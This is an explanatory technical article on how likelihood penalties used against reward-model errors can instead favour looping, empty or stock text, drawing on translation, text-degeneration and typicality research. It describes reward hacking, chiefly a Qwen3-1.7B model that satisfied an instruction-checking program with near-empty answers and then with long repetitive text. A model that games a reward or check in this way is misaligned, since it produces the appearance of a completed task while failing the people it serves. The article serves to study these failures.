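# Repetitive and generic text as a failure of likelihood penalties in reward learning

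## What a likelihood penalty is and why it is used

A likelihood penalty is a safeguard for language models that developers train or steer with an automatic score, called the reward. It lowers the score of any text to which a base model assigns low probability. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained on rewards, so its probabilities roughly indicate how normal a piece of writing is. The reward only approximates what people want, and the usual theory is that it goes wrong mostly on strange text, so steering the output away from such text should keep the reward usable. However, some of the texts a base model rates as most probable are useless, such as one phrase looped for a page, an empty reply or a stock answer, and the penalty can favour them.

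*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained to follow instructions that a program can check. One request was to explain relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. When the program's score was the only reward, the model replied with one sentence about fast objects and another stating that every sentence ends with an emoji. To get real answers back, the team added a bonus for replies to which a frozen copy of the model, taken before this training, assigned high probability given the request. The model then produced long, repetitive text. Average length rose from 485 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,677, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Another AI model, acting as judge, rated the original answers 3.98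 out of 10 and the repetitive ones 1.91. Yet the frozen copy gave the repetitive replies a higher average log-probability per token (−0.68) than the original answers (−1.50), so the measure meant to keep the text normal favored repetition.

### How a model assigns probability to a text

A language model reads and writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these:

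$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. For a reply of any length the product is minute, so people work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Three quantities follow from it:

$$\text{log-likelihood} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$$\text{mean log-likelihood} = \frac{\text{log-likelihood}}{n} \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-\text{mean log-likelihood}}$$

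With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the reply is "It is Paris." The reply has five tokens, including the full stop and an invisible marker that ends the text. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| is | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Paris | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| . | 0.7 | −0.36 |
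| end of text | 0.9 | −0.11 |

The product is about 0.091 and the log-likelihood is −2.40. Dividing the log-likelihood by five gives a mean of −0.48, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.6. This means that, on average, the model's prediction at each step was as uncertain as a choice among 1.6 equally likely tokens. In the Qwen experiment, the repetitive replies had a perplexity of about 2.0 and the original answers about 4.5.

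Whether a penalty uses the total or the mean log-probability matters a good deal. No token can have a probability above 1, so each further token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. The total therefore tends to favour short replies, a bias that Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) observed in practice in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. The mean removes this bias but can favour long, repetitive replies. Suppose the first five tokens of a looping reply have a total log-probability of −5 nats, and each repeated token after that has a probability of 0.95, which adds only about −0.05. After a hundred repeated tokens, the total is about −10.1, far worse than the Paris reply's −2.40, but the mean is about −0.10, far better than the Paris reply's −0.48.

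The ranking of the Qwen replies reverses in the same way. Multiplying the reported averages gives a total of roughly −1,140 nats for the repetitive replies and −730 for the original ones, so a bonus on the total would have ranked the original replies higher. It would also have rewarded the model for writing shorter replies.

### Learned rewards and overoptimisation

The reward in the Qwen experiment is a hand-written program. When nobody can write a program to measure a quality, such as whether a summary is good, developers train a second model to predict human judgments. Both are proxy rewards, stand-ins for what people want.

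Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described the standard recipe. Labellers read a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one; the team released about 65,000 such comparisons. The reward model began as a copy of a summarising model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, *r*. Training adjusted it so that the preferred summary got the higher number, under the assumption that

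$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a predicted preference of about 88%.

These comparisons determine the reward only for the kind of text the labellers saw, and for other text the reward is an extrapolation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains why training makes this worse. The reward model learns from samples of the original language model but has to score samples of the model being trained, and the further that model moves from the original, the less its text resembles the comparisons. The paper's remedy was to keep collecting human labels during training, which helped with summaries but made little difference to simpler style tasks. *Scaling Laws for Reward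 Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) adds that training keeps querying the reward on new text, and the model moves towards poor answers that the reward scores too highly.

The result is overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced it deliberately by training a series of summarising models to optimise the same reward more and more strongly. Labellers then compared each model's output with summaries written by people. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so that a higher reward went with a worse summary.

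The same thing happens without any training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the one with the highest reward is kept. Suppose one kind of bad answer appears once in a thousand samples and wrongly gets the highest reward. A user who gets a single sample will almost never see it. With N = 100, the chance that at least one such answer appears, and is therefore selected, is about 9.5%, and with N = 1,000 it is 63%. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved a general upper limit on the harm from a flawed reward, which grows in proportion to N times the reward's error rate on pairs of ordinary samples, up to a logarithmic factor.

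How soon the harm appears depends on the reward. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024), results got worse beyond N = 32 when the reward model was given little training data. The effect also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a larger N favours candidate robot actions with over-optimistic scores.

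### The penalty and where developers use it

In its plainest form the penalty is one extra term:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = r(x, y) + \lambda \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

The weight λ is positive and the log-likelihood is never above zero, so the term is always a deduction, and a larger one for less probable text. Some authors call it a novelty penalty or a typicality penalty, while others call it a bonus for likelihood, which is the same incentive with a different zero point. Variants replace the total log-likelihood with the mean per token, or with an increasing function of that mean. Yoon and colleagues used the exponential of the mean, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity and conveniently never exceeds 1.

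Likelihood penalties have been used in training for about a decade. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) wanted a network that had learned melodies from data to follow rules of music theory without forgetting what melodies sound like. One of their methods rewarded each note for obeying the rules and added the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original network gave the note. They called this the "simplest and most naïve way" to bring in what the network had learned. The best strategy under this reward is always to play the single highest-scoring note, which leaves no variety. They favoured a KL penalty, which also takes account of the probabilities of the model under training and so rewards it for keeping some variety.

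Likelihood can also help choose among finished samples. Jinnai and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty to best-of-N, as did Ichihara and colleagues after them. Once the choice is a single text, this reduces to a plain likelihood penalty. A rule that always returns the text *y* gives it probability 1, and its divergence from the base model is

$$1 \cdot \log \frac{1}{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} = -\log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

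Subtracting λ times the negative log-likelihood is the same as adding λ times the log-likelihood. The result is sensitive to λ. For 128 responses to one question, about actors who started out on Broadway, Jinnai and colleagues reported divergences from 627 to 5,870. Even with λ at 0.001, that gap is worth more than 5 points, and a lead of 2 points already means a clear winner on the scale above, so a weight that looks negligible can make the base model's likelihoods decide which response wins.

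A cut-off is the third use. Instead of paying for every extra nat, the developer sets a threshold and rejects text that falls below it, or withholds some of its reward. The method that Yoon and colleagues eventually proposed has such a floor. Before training, the original model answers each request with its constraints attached, and the mean log-likelihood of that answer, scored against the request alone, becomes the minimum. A reply below the minimum keeps its points for obeying the constraints and gets no bonus. Above the floor, the bonus does not grow with likelihood. (The method has a ceiling as well, for reasons the looping replies make obvious.)

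### The argument for penalising low likelihood

Early explanations of why a likelihood penalty is used come from work on the KL penalty, which includes the base model's log-likelihood as one of its two terms. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to stop the model "moving too far from the range where r is valid". Stiennon and colleagues wanted to avoid outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the same reason in more detail: a model that stays close to its starting point produces text like the reward model's training data and does not drift into gibberish that happens to score well. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still introduces the KL penalty as a guard against errors in the reward.

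Applied to likelihood alone, the reasoning comes to four premises.

1. A reward makes its serious errors mostly on unfamiliar text, that is, text unlike what it learned from.
2. Unfamiliar text has a low likelihood under the base model.
3. Penalising low likelihood therefore keeps outputs where the reward can be trusted.
4. The most probable text is itself familiar and acceptable. Hardly anyone states this one.

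The overoptimisation results support Premise 1, but they do not show that unfamiliar text is the whole problem. Rafailov and colleagues list a second common explanation, that a learned reward can depend on a feature that merely correlated with quality in the comparisons, such as length. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When the improved version was also shorter, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A slightly longer summary is not unfamiliar text, so there is no particular reason to expect a penalty on improbable text to catch that error.

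Sriraman and Block combine the first two premises into the intuition that outputs unlikely under the reference model are more prone to reward hacking (their term for exploiting a flawed reward). This is reasonable and fits gibberish well, but likelihood depends on exact wording much more than familiarity does. Jinnai and colleagues point out that "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." count as entirely different outputs when the divergence is calculated. They also found only a weak correlation between an output's log-probability and how close its meaning was to the centre of the model's own samples.

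Premise 3 is an inference from the first two, and it holds better for a strict cut-off than for a weighted term. A strict cut-off removes improbable text whatever its reward, but a large enough error in the reward can still outweigh the penalty from a weighted term.

The argument needs the fourth premise because the term is linear in log-likelihood. Raising the log-likelihood by 10 nats earns the same credit whether the text started as gibberish or as a good answer. A term meant only to screen out strange text could stop mattering once the text was normal enough, but this one always rewards higher likelihood. The argument therefore works only if the texts with the highest likelihood under the base model are acceptable.

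Some developers add likelihood for a different reason, and it depends on the fourth premise even more heavily. Yoon and colleagues started from Bayes' rule. For a request *x* with constraints *c*, the best reply is the one that maximises

$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The checking program stands in for the first term, whether the reply meets the constraints. Nothing in the reward covered the second, how likely the reply is as an answer to the request, so the researchers used the frozen model's mean log-likelihood. Likelihood is now the part of the objective meant to measure whether the model answered the question, rather than a safeguard on the reward, and the looping replies scored well on it.

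Stiennon and colleagues noted early on that searching for high-probability text can lead to repetition. They also tested whether log-probability predicted which of two summaries labellers would prefer. On pairs written by their reward-trained models, it agreed with the labellers no more than half the time, which is no better than chance, while the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time.

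## Probable text and typical text

People use the word "normal" for text that is probable, typical, similar to the training data, or of good quality, but any of these properties can occur without any of the others. Confusing them can make it seem true by definition that a base model's most probable texts are acceptable. A text has high probability if its log-likelihood is well above that of nearly all texts of the same length that the model produces on the same prompt. It is typical if its log-likelihood is close to the average for those texts. It resembles the training data if it could pass for a training document, and it has quality if readers find it good for its purpose. A likelihood penalty measures only the first of these properties, probability.

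| Pair | Has the first, lacks the second | Has the second, lacks the first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, typicality | One phrase repeated for a page | Almost any long sample from the model |
| Probability, resemblance | An odd sentence repeated for ten pages | A local news report full of unfamiliar names and figures |
| Probability, quality | "I don't know" in reply to an easy question | An original short story |
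| Typicality, resemblance | A long sample that drifts into incoherence | A famous passage the model has memorised |
| Typicality, quality | A fluent sample that gives a wrong answer | A magazine essay with very surprising wording |
| Resemblance, quality | A spam page | A correct proof in a newly invented notation |

The difference between probability and typicality is hard to see because a typical text sounds like it should be probable. A biased coin illustrates the difference with exact numbers.

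### A coin that favours heads

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and someone tosses it 100 times. The sequence of results represents a text whose only two tokens are heads and tails. The lower the sequence's negative log-likelihood, the more probable it is. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, about 0.69 nats. Each head adds 0.737 bits to the negative log-likelihood, and each tail adds 1.322.

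The mode of a distribution is its most probable single outcome. Here the mode is 100 heads in a row, which has a surprisal of 73.7 bits. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a surprisal of 97.1 bits. The difference of 23.4 bits makes all heads about 11 million times as probable as any one such sequence.

A sequence of all heads is nevertheless extremely unlikely, with a probability of 0.6 to the power of 100, or about 6.5 in 10²³. Each sequence with 60 heads is far less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ of them, and together they have a probability of about 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads have a total probability of about 97%.

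Entropy is the average cost of an outcome, weighted by how often it occurs:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

For one toss this is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits, and for 100 tosses it is 97.1 bits, exactly the cost of a sequence with 60 heads. The typical set contains every sequence whose cost per toss is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

$$\left| -\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(y_1,\dots,y_n) - H \right| \le \varepsilon$$

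With ε = 0.06, the typical set for 100 tosses consists of the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. The all-heads sequence is well outside it, because its surprisal is 0.234 bits per toss below the average.

The asymptotic equipartition property is the theorem that makes this set important. In plain words, the longer a random sequence is, the more certain it becomes that its cost per toss is close to the entropy. Nearly all the probability therefore ends up on sequences that are about equally probable per toss. As a formula:

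$$-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(Y_1,\dots,Y_n) \;\to\; H \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

The arrow means that the probability of the two sides differing by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero as the number of tosses grows. The total negative log-probability is a sum over tosses, so by the law of large numbers its average per toss converges to its expected value.

The contrast grows with length. At 1,000 tosses, a sequence almost never falls outside the same margin, yet all heads is now about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any one sequence with 600 heads. In short sequences, the most probable outcome is less unusual. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, use a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads and only 20 tosses. All heads comes up about 0.08% of the time, while 13, 14 or 15 heads come up more than 53% of the time. For a reply of a few tokens,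 such as the capital of France, the most probable answer may well be the usual one. The problem arises with longer replies that could have been written in many different ways.

### What a penalty does to the coin

A developer who wants sequences that resemble flips of this coin might add a likelihood penalty to discourage strange ones. The penalty correctly ranks the all-tails sequence last, but it also ranks the all-heads sequence first. Changing a tail to a head improves the score by about 0.41 nats, so going from an ordinary sequence to all heads, the mode, improves it by about 16 nats (times the weight λ). The looping replies from Qwen3-1.7B were the text equivalent of the all-heads sequence.

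A test of typicality measures how far a sequence's negative log-likelihood is from the average in either direction. It accepts a sequence with 60 heads and rejects both all tails and all heads, whose negative log-likelihood is about 8 standard deviations below the mean. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built such a test for image models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They noted that the earlier threshold methods they knew of never flagged inputs with abnormally high probability. A cut-off on low likelihood also misses these inputs. It gives no extra reward for all heads, but it does nothing to prevent that sequence if the reward happens to favour it.

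The typicality test also misses some abnormal sequences, because it uses only one number, the log-likelihood. Sixty heads followed by forty tails has a surprisal of 97.1 bits and passes, though nobody would believe that the coin had produced it by chance. Similarly, a reply that is half repeated text and half gibberish could have an ordinary average log-likelihood.

### Why text needs a typical level for each prompt

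Tokens, unlike coin tosses, depend on what came before them. Each head has a surprisal of 0.737 bits regardless of earlier tosses, but a phrase can become more probable each time it recurs. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports a small but significant statistical link between characters even at large separations.

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) gives a toy model with two tokens, in which each new token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. The most probable string repeats one token forever. Its surprisal is 0.15 bits per token, while the model's entropy is 0.47 bits per token. Typical strings switch token about one time in ten. Even this simple dependence makes the most probable string a loop that lies outside the typical set.

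The theorem is also harder to apply when tokens depend on one another. The usual extensions beyond independent tosses require a process whose statistics stay the same over time and whose long-run averages do not depend on the particular run. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, point out that most language models satisfy neither condition. A model may condition on everything written so far, and once a text ends it stays ended. There may therefore be no fixed entropy per token that long texts approach.

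Mudireddy and colleagues proved a version that drops both conditions. Let $H_t$ be the entropy of the model's prediction for token *t*, given the prompt and the text so far. For text sampled from the model,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log p(Y_1,\dots,Y_n \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t \;\to\; 0$$

The proof uses the difference between each token's negative log-probability and its expected value given the preceding tokens. This difference averages zero whatever the preceding tokens are, so the differences at separate positions are uncorrelated and their variances add. The variance of the total over *n* tokens therefore grows no faster than *n*, and the variance of the average shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*. The argument requires only that every token the model can choose has a probability of at least some small fixed minimum.

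This version has a drawback as a guard against degenerate text, because it measures the reference level along the text itself, and that level falls when the text becomes predictable. If the next token in a loop has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has the rest, the token's surprisal is 0.014 bits and the entropy of the prediction is 0.081 bits. That gap is small enough to fit inside many fixed margins. When Mudireddy and colleagues sampled from Llama 3.1 8B, in runs of up to 10,240 tokens, the surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of this running entropy, even though the very long samples could be ungrammatical and repetitive.

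To catch a loop, the reference level has to come from other texts. Meister and colleagues estimated it separately for each story prompt or news article by sampling 100 texts from the model and averaging their costs:

$$\hat H(x) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p\big(y^{(m)} \mid x\big), \qquad M = 100$$

The spread of the same samples gives a margin. They used one standard deviation, in a study of how cost relates to human ratings.

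A single level would not work for all prompts because entropy varies too much. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) converts entropy per token into an effective number of choices for the next token. Near the start of a reply, this number can drop from about 12 in a base model to about 1.2 in a version tuned to follow instructions, which is a drop in entropy from roughly 2.5 nats to 0.18. A reply with a mean log-likelihood of −0.18 would therefore be ordinary for the tuned model but suspiciously probable for the base model. The prompt also affects entropy, in ways that are hard to guess. Giving a model more of a news article tended to narrow its choices, while a longer list of banned words widened them.

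Entropy also changes along the text, but findings on the direction seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues usually saw it fall as a reply went on. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, saw it rise over samples of up to 1,024 tokens. The sampling method probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues drew only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability at each step, while Cao and colleagues allowed every token, including rare ones that can derail the text that follows. A developer therefore has to choose a sampling method before estimating the typical level.

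The coin sequences in the example all have 100 tosses, but replies differ in length, so a fair comparison needs negative log-probabilities per token, and preferably samples of similar length. These per-token values also vary more among short texts. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), per-token estimates for 925 Reddit stories fluctuated around a predicted value as the stories grew longer. A margin suited to a long essay would wrongly reject many good one-line answers.

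The estimate also needs enough samples. When Yang and colleagues increased the number from 4 to 64 for one model, the estimated entropy kept rising. They attribute this to small samples missing the long tail of improbable outputs. Using too few samples would therefore set the reference level too low and make some ordinary replies look too surprising.

### Typical of the model, but not of people

Plain sampling draws each token according to the model's own probabilities, so long samples are nearly always typical of the model. Typicality does not guarantee quality, however, and the text is often poor, which Ahmed and Singh call a paradox. They attribute it to a difference between the model's typical set and that of human language, which can exist even when the model predicts human text well one token at a time. The model's context is human text during training but its own output during generation,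 so small errors accumulate. The known mathematical bound on the resulting mismatch in entropy loosens as the text gets longer. An error per token of only one divided by the length makes the bound too loose to rule anything out.

Cao and colleagues gave prompts to base models with up to about 70 billion parameters and compared each model's surprisal (negative log-probability) per token on its own continuations and on human-written text. Surprisal stayed steady or fell slightly over the human text but rose steadily over the model's samples, so a long human text was more probable than the model's typical output. Scale did little to reduce this mismatch for Wikipedia articles and stories. At the fitted rate of improvement, a model ten times as large would have a mismatch only about 11% smaller, whereas for code the same increase in size would roughly halve it. Instruction tuning lowered the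 entropy of the models' output, and in the largest models it lowered it so much that their own text became more probable than human text.

A developer who replaces a likelihood penalty with a typicality test has to choose where to centre the test. If it is centred on samples from a base model, it may penalise good human writing for being too probable. Centring it on human text avoids this problem but requires human answers to comparable prompts. Nalisnick and colleagues detected unfamiliar images markedly better when they centred the test on the training set instead of the model's samples.

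At the level of single words, human writing looks closer to typical text than to the most probable text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) found that the information carried by each word in human text is about equal to the model's entropy at that point, whereas several popular generation methods produce much more probable strings. Individual texts can still be far from typical. Mudireddy and colleagues scored an article from *Harper's Magazine* with Llama 3.1 8B, and its surprisal was several standard deviations above the running entropy. They computed that entropy from only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, which lowers it and probably exaggerates the gap. But there is no obvious reason why an essay in a respected magazine should be typical under Llama.

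An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was atypical in the other direction. The model had memorised it and gave each next token a probability of about 99% on average, so the excerpt's negative log-probability was several standard deviations below the running entropy. A random sample would still diverge from Carroll's wording after about 100 tokens on average, so sampling would almost never reproduce the whole passage. Given the passage's opening as a prompt, a likelihood penalty would nevertheless score the memorised text above almost any new continuation.

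## How people judge the most probable text

The fourth premise of the argument for a likelihood penalty is that a base model's most probable texts are acceptable. Researchers can check this by finding those texts, or close approximations, and judging their quality. Most of the work that did this is several years old and was not about reward learning. Translation researchers wanted to know why a more thorough search produced worse translations, and text generation researchers wanted to know why their models' output kept repeating itself.

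### The most probable translation is often empty

In the late 2010s, developers of translation models usually used beam search to look for a probable translation. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial translations by one token, keeps the most probable results, and repeats. Greedy search keeps only one partial translation at each step. Both methods can miss the most probable translation because it may begin with a less probable token.

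Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Each added token lowers a translation's total log-likelihood, so a partial translation that already scores below a complete one can never end up scoring above it. The search uses the score of beam search's result as its initial threshold, explores all the alternatives, and drops each one as soon as it scores below the best complete translation found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences, using a standard English-to-German model of the time. BLEU in the table measures word overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

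| Search method | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the marker that ends the text. This was true of nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. The usual search methods produced usable translations because they failed to find the most probable one. A larger, carefully tuned system reduced the problem, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

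Ruling out the empty output did not help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, the search returned many that were just over that minimum. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable translations of one sentence, with the empty one first and the best one tenth.

These results concern the total log-likelihood. Stahlberg and Byrne also searched for the translation with the highest mean log-likelihood per token, on the roughly half of the test set where the search finished in reasonable time. This search had a BLEU score of 36.4, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search and 27.2 for an exact search on the total. The 0.6-point gap is small, so by BLEU the translations with the highest mean were about as good as the usual ones, although Stahlberg and Byrne took the gap as a sign that averaging does not repair the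 model. However, the search covered a limited range of lengths (they give 1.2 times the source length as an example of an upper limit), so it could not have returned a page-long loop.

*Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) examines models that produce the inflected form of a word. Greedy search often found the most probable output, which was almost never the empty string. This fits the earlier point about short answers. Whether Premise 4 fails therefore depends on the task. It fails badly for total log-likelihood in translation, and it is least reliable where a reply can be long and take many forms.

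### How probable human writing is

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues studied that more open kind of writing in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with about 770 million parameters, the openings of web pages and had it continue them for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 continuations with each of several methods and compared their perplexity with that of the human originals. They also counted how often a continuation ended in a loop, a phrase repeated at least three times in a row.

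Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, here 95%. The mean log-likelihoods in the table follow from the reported perplexities.

| Text | Perplexity | Mean log-likelihood (nats) | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | −0.39 | 28.9% |
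| Greedy search | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.7% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 | −1.93 | 0.8% |
| Human | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.3% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | −2.57 | 0.4% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | −3.12 | 0.2% |

Language models assign human writing a much lower probability than greedy text. Over 200 tokens, the difference in log-probability is about 420 nats. If a likelihood penalty were applied to the total log-probability with a weight of only 0.01, the greedy text would start with a decisive lead of about 4 points of reward.

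Beam search gives fewer loops than greedy search in this table, but that doesn't show that its text is better. The continuations got shorter as the beam widened, which left less room for a loop. For one prompt, about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns, a beam width of 32 produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. At widths of 64 and above, the model stopped immediately after the prompt, giving an empty output as in the translation example.

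The paper has less evidence on what readers think than on loops. Its main human evaluation left out greedy and beam search. For the sampling methods, it used HUSE, a measure of how hard it is to tell model text from human text using readers' judgments of how typical each passage seems and the passage's probability under the model. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, and top-k sampling with k = 40 scored 0.19. But a set of passages can score badly because their probability under the model is too high, whatever readers think of them. Learning how quality changes with likelihood required ratings of text across the whole range of likelihoods.

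### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, did this with the same size of GPT-2. Each prompt was the first 20 words of a web document, and each continuation had exactly 30 tokens, so length could not affect the comparison. They chose 100 continuations from a large set to cover a wide range of log-likelihoods. A pool of 146 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

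Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 nats and fell above that. The paper calls this the likelihood trap. Over 30 tokens, the turning point averages −1.94 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 7.

Three continuations of a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, illustrate the curve. The least probable was a string of unrelated words. The second, with a log-likelihood of −74, discussed the team and one of its players, as a sports report might. The most probable, at −14, added a few words and then copied the prompt's first sentence.

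The turning point is well above the average log probability of human text in Holtzman and colleagues' table (−2.52 nats per token). The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and lengths, but it suggests that readers can like text somewhat more probable than ordinary human writing. Greedy and beam search produce text far more probable than that, at about −0.4 nats per token.

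The shape of the curve is better established than the exact point where it turns. The published curve has only 20 points, each an average of five continuations. Raters also disagreed a good deal. In a separate check of how consistently workers preferred one continuation to another, agreement was about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meister and colleagues later found a turn in ratings of stories from a different GPT-2 model, which gives some independent support that the turn exists.

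Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding likelihood only up to the turning point. Their method, selective sampling, drew continuations from the model, discarded any with a log-likelihood above −58.09, and accepted the rest with a probability that increased with their likelihood. Raters consistently scored the results below those of the standard sampling methods.

They suggest two reasons, both relevant to any penalty with a ceiling. The first is that a single ceiling does not suit all prompts. Only 0.5% of samples exceeded it in the histogram they show for one prompt, but nearly half did for some other prompts, and discarding those samples left the worse ones.

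Second, texts with equal likelihood can differ in quality. The team paired continuations with the same total log-likelihood from different methods. Raters clearly preferred low-temperature samples to plain ones. Low-temperature sampling shifts probability towards the likelier tokens at every step. Like the half-repeated, half-garbled reply described earlier, a plain sample may reach the same total by combining very predictable stretches with a few bizarre words.

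### The expected information hypothesis

Meister and colleagues proposed the expected information hypothesis, which holds that text people find human-like has a negative log-likelihood close to the average for natural language, and that text far from this average in either direction seems unnatural. The intuition is that very surprising text is hard to process, while very predictable text communicates little.

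Nobody knows the true distribution of natural language, so the test used the band described earlier. A text passes if its negative log-likelihood is within one standard deviation of the average for the model's own samples on the same prompt. For example, if the samples for a story prompt average 300 nats with a standard deviation of 40, stories between 260 and 340 nats pass, and a looping story at 90 nats fails.

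The team tested stories from a version of GPT-2 trained on writing prompts, and news summaries from BART, a model that rewrites an input text. They generated text in several ways, from plain sampling to beam search, and had five people score each text from 0 to 7 on two qualities, which for stories were fluency and naturalness. In all, people rated more than 3,000 texts, including human-written ones.

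For stories, the human texts and the best-rated model texts had probabilities close to the model's average, while the worst-rated texts were mostly far more probable. Texts inside the band had significantly higher ratings than texts outside it (p < 0.001). In a second test, the human text and the three best-rated texts for each prompt fell inside the band more often than plain samples from the model, a difference significant at the 1% level. Dividing by length gave the same pattern, so brevity does not explain it.

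The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than the band allows, because nearly all the generation methods favour probable text. The comparison is therefore mostly between text near the model's average and text that is too probable. This is the comparison that matters for premise 4, and the result counts against the premise. The evidence gives weaker support to the claim that the model's average is ideal. Some of the difference in ratings may also come from effects of greedy and beam search other than likelihood.

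Text whose likelihood is near the model's average is not necessarily good either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, raters scored plain sampling lowest among the standard methods, even though its output is nearly always typical of the model.

### Adding repetition to good text

All these studies compare different texts, so other differences between the texts could explain the results. A more controlled approach is to damage a good text in a known way and see whether its likelihood falls.

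Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, repeated the last few tokens of 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles and measured the perplexity of the results with GPT-2 Large. If perplexity tracked quality, the repetition should have raised it.

| Repeated at the end | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
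| Nothing | 412 | – |
| Last token, once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token, 3 times | 88 | 25% |
| Last token, 12 times | 35 | 0.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, once | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, 3 times | 14 | 0% |
| Last 10 tokens, 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

The means exaggerate the effect because some passages were only a few words long. Such passages can have enormous perplexities, which fall sharply when any predictable tokens follow. The right-hand column is more informative. Doubling a single word, as a person might by mistake, usually raised perplexity, but adding three extra copies of a ten-token phrase lowered it in every passage.

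In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of very short passages by using 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of roughly 256 tokens. They added copies of each paragraph's last four tokens to its end, so that a paragraph ending in "hard to miss." continued with "hard to miss. hard to miss." and so on. The original paragraphs had a perplexity of 21.8 under GPT-2 Large, which fell to 15.5 with 10 copies, 10.7 with 20, and 8.1 with 30.

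Thirty copies add 120 tokens, but a rough calculation from these averages suggests that they lowered the total log-likelihood very little. So even a penalty on the total, which cannot reward this kind of repetition, barely discourages it.

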